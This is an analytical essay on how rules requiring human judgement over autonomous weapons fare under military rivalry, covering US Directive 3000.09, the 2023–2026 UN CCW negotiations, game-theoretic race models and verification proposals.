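# How long rules requiring human judgement over lethal force last under competitive pressure

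## What the rules require and how a rule can lose its force

A human-judgement requirement is a rule that a person must exercise judgement before, or over, a lethal or other high-stakes action by a machine. Many armed forces have such a rule for weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, and some laws and companies set comparable rules for civil machines and software. The rule has drawbacks because people decide more slowly than computers, need a working link to the weapon, and can follow only a few targets at a time. Competitive pressure is the military or commercial disadvantage of keeping that slower human step when a rival may drop it. The rule's durability is how long it keeps its force under that pressure, in its wording, in how officials interpret it and in what operators do.

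### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually begin by classifying them by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If no person approves its actions or watches with the power to stop them, the human is out of the loop.

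The official American definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, presents them alongside terms such as "human in the loop." The definitions depend on who selects the target and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is.

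- A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The everyday example is a fire-and-forget missile: the crew choose a tank and launch, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way.
- An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Some loitering munitions work this way. A crew sends one to circle over an area, and it dives on any radar whose signal matches its stored list, although nobody on the crew picked out that radar.
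- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same while an operator monitors it and can halt the attack. The Phalanx gun on many warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, with a sailor standing by to stop it.

Some weapons are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A single weapon may have both modes, so that its category depends on a setting. And an operator who selects a "group" of targets has not necessarily looked at each member of it. At diplomatic talks in Geneva in September 2026, the chair recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping the attackers have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified, according to a United Nations transcript. If the attackers name only a class of object, such as any tank in a valley, and the machine decides which members of the class to strike, the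 weapon counts as autonomous.

### What counts as enough judgement

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service explains that it refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive's phrase does not require anyone to approve each strike. A US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. An officer who studies an area, sets the hours and the type of target, and then launches may have met the standard without seeing what the weapon hits. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports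 have said it does.

Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which also has no agreed definition. The advocacy group Article 36 (2024) says states must not permit any weapon or practice in the use of force that lacks it. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control, and cared more about the standard's content than its name.

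Even supporters of "meaningful human control", the stricter standard, do not generally insist that a person fire every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told negotiators that the law of war requires control over a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Meaningful human control, as its supporters use the term, ties human control to a particular attack and makes its absence a reason to forbid the weapon. In practice, the American standard of "appropriate" judgement instead lets the department that wants to field the weapon decide how much judgement is enough.

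The number of governments that back the stricter standard is less certain than the usual figure of 42 suggests. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, lists 42 states as advocates of meaningful human control, based on a joint statement of September 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the 42 considered the draft then under discussion a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and were ready to move ahead. Support for negotiating over a text is only a loose measure of how many states share a standard.

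An article in The Cove compares the wordings that America's allies use. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight". The wider British policy framework adopts the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but achieves it "through context-appropriate human involvement", which gives it a flexibility like that of the American wording. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Australia has no published operational standard. Its defence AI policy of March 2026 requires only lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. In practice, the article reports, Australian commanders serving alongside partners work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. A junior partner can therefore end up with a standard that its own government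 never chose. The same body of law underlies all these formulas, but they imply different procedures, training and record-keeping for the operator.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the member states told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" without settling what kind it would be. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft called the "rolling text", and the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

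On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a review conference of the convention decided to start drafting rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had tried and failed to launch negotiations on a rulebook. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News reports that activists accused military powers, including Russia and the United States, of blocking stronger language. Russia argued in September that existing law is enough. It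 called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods.

The July 2024 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". It also extended its description of autonomous weapons to systems needing only "nominal human input after activation", which Article 36 welcomed as a guard against loopholes. By November 2024 the stronger word "control" had replaced "involvement", and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists among that draft's provisions a prohibition on using systems that operate without such control and judgement. Article 36 (2025) approved of combining a duty to ensure control with a ban on using systems that lack it.

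In May 2025 the word order changed to "human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair also asked delegations whether people could exercise this judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, kept the phrase and set out measures to put it into practice. It said states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may undertake by itself. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission without a human and that someone can deactivate it in time. But the draft no longer contained the clause on nominal input, and Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition.

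Human Rights Watch had also protested that the December draft dropped a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Similar language was back by July 2026, but the July draft had lost a restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for that restriction to be restored, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

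The sharpest argument came in the group's last week, when the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The exchange appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record. Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could lead readers to expect ongoing human control while the weapon was operating, whereas judgement could also take place in design, mission planning and activation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use requires. Pakistan preferred the old wording. Its delegate said that if "human" no longer applied to "control", someone could read the text as allowing a machine to control itself. This objection has force, since the November 2024 draft had also put control first, but as "human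 control and judgement", where "human" applied to both nouns.

A second, more important dispute concerned timing. The chair's proposal let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway replied that a decision made before activation is only sometimes enough, since the law requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan saw a risk that a forecast made in good faith would replace any real ability to restrain the weapon. Ireland proposed instead that people keep the ability to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore called that unworkable in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the wording did not demand constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law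 calls for one. This answers the general objection but not Singapore's example, because in an engagement of a few seconds that moment may pass before anyone can act.

The reversed order was still in place the following week, when the chair of a preparatory meeting presented a requirement of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the result fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to begin negotiations.

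The text was never in force, so this history is not clear evidence of rivalry wearing down a rule. The reluctant delegations argued from law and feasibility, and under consensus a few states can weaken a text whatever their motives. The Associated Press attributes the obstruction to the leading developers, including Russia and the United States, wanting fewer restrictions. That is plausible given their interests, but the debate itself cannot confirm it.

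### Text, interpretation and practice

A rule can last or fail at three levels: its text, what officials and lawyers take that text to permit, and what commanders and operators do when they face a real target under time pressure.

Turkey's statement on the last evening of the September talks is a clear example of interpretation. Before the group adopted its report, the United Nations transcript records the Turkish delegate saying that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not imply constant direct control. Turkey also reads the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. A defence ministry could later rely on that reading without any change to the text.

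The Cove describes a commander who receives an AI-generated strike recommendation from a partner's system at 02:47. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise it, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. No published procedure covers the case, so the commander invents one. A human is in the loop throughout, but whether that person assesses the case or approves it as a formality depends on things the rule does not mention, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

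A rule may weaken in at least seven ways. The table gives the layer where each usually begins, and several can spread to the other layers.

| How the rule weakens | Layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Text | A ministry cancels its directive and issues no successor (a hypothetical case; the 2023 US directive cancelled the 2012 one but reissued it). |
| Narrower scope | Text | The December 2025 UN draft no longer covered weapons that need only nominal human input. |
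| Redefinition | Text or interpretation | Officials count a limit in the software as "control", though no person decides anything during the attack. |
| Exemption or waiver | Text | The US deputy secretary of defence may waive senior review, the special approval for some autonomous weapons, for "urgent military need". |
| Advance authorisation | Interpretation | A commander approves a type of target and an area on Monday, and the weapon picks its target on Tuesday. |
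| Less time per decision | Practice | A commander who once had an hour to check a target now has ninety seconds. |
| Non-enforcement | Practice | A unit uses a weapon outside its approved role and nobody investigates. |

Some of these have legitimate uses. An exemption may cover a case where the rule made little sense to begin with, and military commanders have long authorised actions in advance. Directive 3000.09, for instance, exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, but not from the standard of appropriate judgement. An exception weakens the rule when it grows to cover the cases the rule was written for.

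Some of these layers are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. Repealing a rule leaves a dated document, and reinterpreting it may leave a legal memorandum or a statement like Turkey's, if the government publishes it. Armed forces seldom release records of shorter decisions or unpunished breaches, and the accounts that do emerge are hard to verify. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously to journalists, described approvals of AI-recommended targets in Gaza after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejects the figures and maintains that its systems aid human analysis. Neither an unchanged text nor a single report of hasty approvals is therefore strong evidence of whether a rule still works.

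### Where the pressure comes from

Speed is the most familiar source. Singapore's air-defence example is the extreme case, because the attacker controls the timing and a person may have no chance to intervene usefully once the engagement begins. The ninety-second authorisation is a milder and probably more common case, in which a person can still decide, but each further check uses up time in which the target may move.

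Human judgement is also harder to maintain as the number of weapons grows. A crew that can judge one incoming missile may not manage forty, and the American directive already makes special provision for "saturation attacks", which aim to overwhelm a defence by volume. The same problem arises in attack. Norway wanted the UN text to limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out before some kind of reauthorisation, since that keeps results close to what the commander intended. Such a limit adds little work with a single munition, but with several hundred in the air it would seriously burden whoever must renew the permission. The chair's proposal in the final week left out the explicit reference to the number of engagements.

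Jamming can prevent a person from approving or stopping a weapon's attack, and a remotely operated weapon is useless once its link is cut. The Congressional Research Service lists the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied as a principal reason for wanting autonomous weapons. In these conditions, an armed force may have no slower option to fall back on, and must make its judgement before launch or forgo the mission.

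Fear of a rival differs from the other three because it can arise without a battle, from a belief about what someone else is building. Senior American defence officials have stated that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Such a belief can overestimate or underestimate what rivals have built. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described these weapons as not yet in widespread development. In September a delegate from Panama told the Geneva meeting that they were already in use.

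## Theory: why rivalry should weaken the rule and what could hold it

Fear of a rival can undo a human-judgement requirement even if neither side wants to lose it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows why, and what would have to be true for the rule to survive.

### A game between two states

In this example, two rival states each require a person to approve attacks by autonomous weapons. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep the rule or drop it. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher is better. State A's result comes first in each cell.

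| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping the rule is better for A whatever B does (a "dominant" strategy), and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on strategic scenarios, uses the same structure for a defence minister deciding whether to accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons.

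The table leaves out the accidents that dropping the rule can cause. Without a human check, a weapon may shoot down a friendly aircraft, as air-defence weapons have done, or start an exchange of fire that nobody ordered. Let c be the expected harm from such accidents to the state that drops the rule, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Dropping the rule then yields 4 − c against a rival that keeps it and 2 − c against one that drops it, while keeping it still yields 3 and 1. If c exceeds 1, keeping the rule is better in both cases. With c at 1.5, for example, a state that drops the rule gets 2.5 instead of 3, or 0.5 instead of 1. Such a state would keep the rule out of self-interest, with or without a treaty.

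There is a single threshold only because dropping the rule gains a state 1 whether its rival keeps or drops it. If being the only state to drop the rule were worth 3.5 instead of 4, and the penalty for dropping it were between 0.5 and 1, each state would prefer to keep the rule if its rival kept it and drop it if its rival dropped it. The outcome would then depend on what each expected the other to do.

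The cost c also covers only the harm that the deciding government feels. Civilians killed abroad count to the extent that the government cares about them or suffers diplomatically for their deaths. A weapon can therefore be very dangerous to other people and still have a c below 1.

### Repetition, uncertainty and hidden choices

Real rivals face this choice repeatedly. Suppose c is zero, and each state keeps the rule until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A state that breaks the rule first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it if 3/(1 − d) is at least 4 + 2d/(1 − d), which requires d to be at least 0.5. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach, the first state to break the rule gets 4 twice, and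 d must be at least about 0.71. The threat of retaliation can therefore protect the rule even when c is zero, but it weakens as breaches become harder to detect.

Retaliation can also follow a mistake. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) recounts that Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. The paper also cites James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war and that one-sided restraint was rare.

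Nobody knows c with any confidence for a weapon that has seen little combat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes a cycle in which people first overrate a new technology and later, after disappointments, trust it less than it deserves. If states follow this cycle, they would underestimate c early on and might drop the rule when the weapons are least mature.

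States may also be slow to share what they learn about accidents. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can warn others of a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it. A warning therefore gives rivals a hint of the laboratory's progress, and under some conditions a rival responds by speeding up. In the model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often. An armed force that had seen its own autonomous weapon fail would have a similar reason to stay silent.

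The game also lets a state only keep the rule or drop it, but a state could instead keep the rule and weaken it in practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an AI arms race in which each side chooses how much safety to retain, and rivalry pushes both towards the lowest workable level. For a human-judgement requirement, that level would be nominal approval, in which a person still approves each strike but has no time to assess it. This seems likelier than open repeal, because the state gains most of the speed that repeal would bring while its allies, its public and its rival still see a rule in place.

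### Models of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of how competition erodes precautions. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its probability of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

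When no team knows anyone's capability, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking and e measures the enmity between teams. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take full precautions. If two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to two thirds.

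If the human check is treated as the model's precaution, the model implies that such rules fare worst when there are many hostile competitors. The model's percentages do not apply to military rivalry, because the model assumes a single race with a single prize. Military rivalry has no set end, and a state that loses its lead can try to regain it.

Recent models allow more room for restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The model sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and lets the loss from catastrophe exceed the value of winning. Both states pause if they both rate that loss high enough, and race if they both rate it low. Between those levels, they face a trust game like the one above. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard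 races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

The last case suggests that the weaker side may be the first to drop a human-judgement rule. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this, as human players' unsafe choices were linked to their position in the race and to what their opponent did. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

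Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study repetition in more depth in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern in their main analysis. If it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels, either can be stable. Patience and faster safety progress favour restraint. Concealment undermines it, because a firm that hides its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

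Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency. The results are compatible because the models differ. In Armstrong's model, teams decide once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes both effects. Verification calms the early stages of a race, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. For weapons, it would probably help for each side to see whether the other still has a working human check, but it might do harm for each to see exactly how far ahead the other's weapons are.

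These models all concern AI developers, and none includes a weapon with a human approval step. This difference matters most for how much harm an accident does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends the game for everyone, which an autonomous weapon would not do by destroying the wrong truck. Most conventional weapons seem to belong in the low-risk range, where racing prevails, and nuclear weapons nearer the high-risk end.

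### A time budget for air defence

A simple calculation shows when Singapore's objection about air defence holds. In this illustration, which describes no actual weapon, the missiles arrive together, radar detects them at 25 km, and the defence must stop them before they come within 2 km. The defence needs 10 seconds to react. A single officer assesses and approves targets one at a time, taking 8 seconds for each.

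| Missile speed | Time to cover 23 km | Time left for decisions | Complete approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 77 seconds | 67 seconds | 8 |
| 800 m/s | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 2 |
| 1,700 m/s | 13.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 0 |

Approving each missile individually in a raid of twenty at 300 m/s would take 160 seconds, more than twice the time available. If the officer approves the whole raid at once, a single 8-second decision is fast enough for the defence to work. But the officer is then deciding whether to attack everything the system has classed as hostile in that part of the sky, rather than whether a particular object is a hostile missile. If one of the twenty objects is an airliner, nobody examines it separately.

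Civil automation has the same trade-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that approving each case turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows, while reviewing results in aggregate can handle the volume but reveals individual harm late. In air defence, aggregate review would reveal the harm only after the missile had hit.

At 1,700 m/s there is not enough time for even a single group approval. The officer must either give it before the radar detects anything, which makes it an advance authorisation, or have more time. Detecting the missiles at about 33 km instead of 25 would allow one 8-second approval, and detecting them at about 128 km would allow all eight. Horowitz makes a similar point about nuclear early warning, where recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to think. Speed therefore does not always remove human judgement, and the outcome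 depends partly on whether a state spends its money on better sensors or on faster automatic fire.

### Machine speed and reliable weapons

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that the demand for speed will spread well beyond missile defence, because a weapon that waits for a remote operator loses to one that does not. Once a leading state deploys autonomous weapons, others can follow cheaply, because autonomy is mostly software. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines. He qualified this commitment by adding that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

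Their larger worry is escalation. If two swarms of armed drones face each other in a crisis, each side's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. They offer a commercial parallel from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million on Amazon. One of the sellers eventually stepped in before anyone bought the book, but in a clash between swarms people might have no time to intervene. The parallel shows that such spirals can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often they would happen between armed forces that had prepared for them.

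The danger of autonomous weapons could also give militaries a reason to keep humans in control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. In his 2026 article, he argues that "militaries want their systems to work". Commanders dislike losing control of their weapons, modern armed forces test equipment strictly, and doubts about validating AI have been a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, noting that the risk of weapons attacking their own side gives armed forces an incentive to keep people as a fail-safe.

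This reliability argument is probably the best reason to expect restraint without a treaty, because it relies on the self-interest of the people who use the weapons. It assumes that c is high and that commanders know it. But commanders want a weapon that works, so the human check serves their interest only while it makes the weapon work better. As the machine improves, c falls. Horowitz himself points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes and that algorithms might reduce them. If the weapon performs better in tests without the officer, the same concern for reliability becomes a reason to remove the officer.

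Tests can also mislead. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can rehearse an encounter with an enemy's unknown software, so a weapon may pass every trial and still fail in its first real battle. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that military AI competition is a true arms race but warns that believing in one could lead states to cut corners on testing. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to take more dangerous risks with AI if they doubt that their own weapons would survive a first strike. The reliability argument is therefore weakest for frightened states, which have the most reason to drop the rule.

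### Why software limits are hard to verify

Inspection matters only to states that would break the rule if their rivals did. But it may not show whether a rival is complying, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look identical to one that does not. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference may be one checkbox on a screen, which an operator could change back minutes after the inspectors had left.

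Nuclear arms control could rely on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable test for AI.

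Lamberth and Scharre consider several substitutes:

- Devices on the weapon could monitor its software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. But a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like a violation.
- Manufacturers could build the permitted behaviour into hardware that nobody can easily alter.
- States could restrict visible features, for example by banning all small armed drones whatever their software. This is easier to check, but it gives up the distinction between weapons with and without human judgement.

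A narrower inspection might reveal less. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes examining only enough software to show that AI cannot control certain functions, such as the use of force. Any inspection may still expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that this loss of security may outweigh the benefits of an agreement.

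Altmann and Sauer prefer to check compliance after an attack. Their "glass box" would keep a tamper-proof record of the data passing between a weapon and its operators, and a state under suspicion would hand the encrypted record to an international body. Of these proposals, this comes closest to checking the human judgement that the rule requires, since the record could show that a person had approved an attack and how many seconds the approval took, though not what the person was thinking. Because the record would arrive after the attack, and only if the suspected state cooperated, it might deter routine violations in a long rivalry better than a single decisive one.

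### Vague and specific wording

Flexible wording is useful when technology changes quickly. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" can apply to weapons its drafters never imagined, while a precise rule may miss them. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed. Vague terms are also easier for rivals to accept. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement" for AI policy, meaning one that people can support in practice while disagreeing about the reasons.

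A rule's wording can last because it forbids so little. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, warn that "ambiguous agreements run the risk of a slippery slope to widespread use". States restrain themselves when they know what is forbidden and expect rivals to respond to a breach, and an unclear rule makes breaches hard to identify. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a warning by the researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts that "human-in-the-loop" may come to mean someone pressing a confirmation button with little insight into what the system is doing. In that case, the phrase would still be in use even though people no longer exercised the judgement it was meant to require.

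Repeated-game theory gives some support to both clear and vague wording. Clear wording makes retaliation credible, which helps the rule to last. But it also makes an accidental breach unmistakable, which can lead to retaliation and escalation, as happened after the bombing of London in 1940. Vague wording lets a government overlook an ambiguous incident, but its rival can exploit that patience.

A precise rule does not help if people cannot obey it. A requirement to approve every target individually is clear, but the time budget shows that an air-defence crew facing missiles at 1,700 m/s would have to break it or lose the ship. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that early rules for new technology address a weapon's intended purpose and avoid technical details that may change. Their model is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which has held so far. The comparison is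 imperfect because a laser's design and the injuries it causes give some evidence of its purpose, while a decision can leave the same evidence whether or not it was made with care.

Limits on area, duration and the number of attacks, like those in the December 2025 UN draft, look more promising. They leave room for different weapons and can produce records that someone could check. But Scharre and Lamberth find throughout the history of arms control that complete bans have generally held better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances and not in others. These limits share that weakness with a human-judgement requirement, which permits the weapon and regulates how people use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's historical test of which norms hold gives further reason to doubt that clear wording alone is enough.

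## The written rule: the US directive from 2012 to 2026

The United States has tested flexible wording the longest. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023, and President Donald Trump ordered a new version in June 2026. The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has been in the text throughout. How much that matters depends on the surrounding clauses, which determine who reviews a weapon before troops receive it and which weapons can skip review.

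### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

The 2023 revision was due more to a deadline than to a change of policy. Pentagon rules require the department to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for the policy, told reporters that this timetable prompted the release, and Breaking Defense, a trade publication, quotes him calling the result "not a major policy change". (He is the same Horowitz who argues that armed forces want weapons that work.) The Department of Defense also cited changes in its organisation and in the world. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, on an official military website, that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". The text still grew from 15 pages to 24, and a second Breaking Defense article compares the two versions.

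| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined | The same phrase, still undefined |
| Autonomous weapon | Attacks without further intervention by "a human operator" | Attacks without further intervention by "an operator" |
| Senior review | Before formal development and again before fielding | The same two stages, with a flowchart and a permanent working group to advise |
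| Exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles | Supervised defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same, extended to networked defences |
| Exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles | None | Supervised weapons that attack equipment only |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for "urgent military need" | The same |

The new definition omits the word "human", which appears in the 2012 wording preserved in a notice by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Pakistan's concern at the United Nations that a machine might then control itself does not apply here, because the US glossary defines an operator as a person.

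Senior review happens twice, before formal development and before fielding, and three officials must all approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

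Before development, they verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or stop or ask an operator for more input. Before fielding, the department must show that the equipment, training and procedures allow that judgement in practice. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

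In the directive's glossary, the U.S. Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The officials therefore do not have to insist on the safest possible weapon, and if a rival seems to be pulling ahead, they could accept more risk without any change to the text.

The 2023 version widened the exemptions from senior review. A supervised weapon that defends a base no longer has to be located at that base to qualify. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that the human supervisor can be far from the weapon, and that the weapon may keep firing if the network goes down. The directive's definitions count against the second point. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that its operators can end an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among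 the causes of failure. A remote battery that keeps firing after the enemy cuts its link arguably falls outside the exemption. But the directive does not address that case directly, and a service under missile attack would have strong reason to prefer the looser reading.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and harder to limit. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that if a drone is in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending it. Limiting the targets to equipment does little to protect people, since equipment such as a tank can have a crew inside.

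### One drone and the review

A hypothetical small armed drone can circle for half an hour and recognise vehicles with its camera. In the first version, an operator sees a tank on a screen and marks it, and the drone dives at it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review. The same is true if the operator marks four tanks driving in a column, because a particular formation counts as a specific target group. The drone still needs testing and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgement.

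The manufacturer then adds a search mode, in which the drone attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds within ten square kilometres. The directive treats a model of tank as a general class, not a specific group, so the drone is now autonomous. It needs senior review even if crews rarely use the new mode, because the requirement covers weapons that have both modes. A single software update thus brings senior officials into the decision, which is presumably what the rule's drafters wanted.

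The search mode could still reach a battlefield without them. Suppose the army assigns the drone to protect an uncrewed supply truck, has an operator supervise it and limits it to attacking equipment. The 2023 exemption then applies, even though the drone may search for and attack tanks around the truck much as it would anywhere else. Combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or a type of operation, must keep exempt weapons within their exempt roles. But the directive sets no distance limit, so somebody would have to judge whether an attack two kilometres from the truck was still defence.

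The army could also put off the review. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, a phase that includes early prototypes and field experiments. Crews could therefore test the search mode in exercises for years. The drone counts as fielded under the directive once a unit uses it in real operations, even if the army still calls it a prototype.

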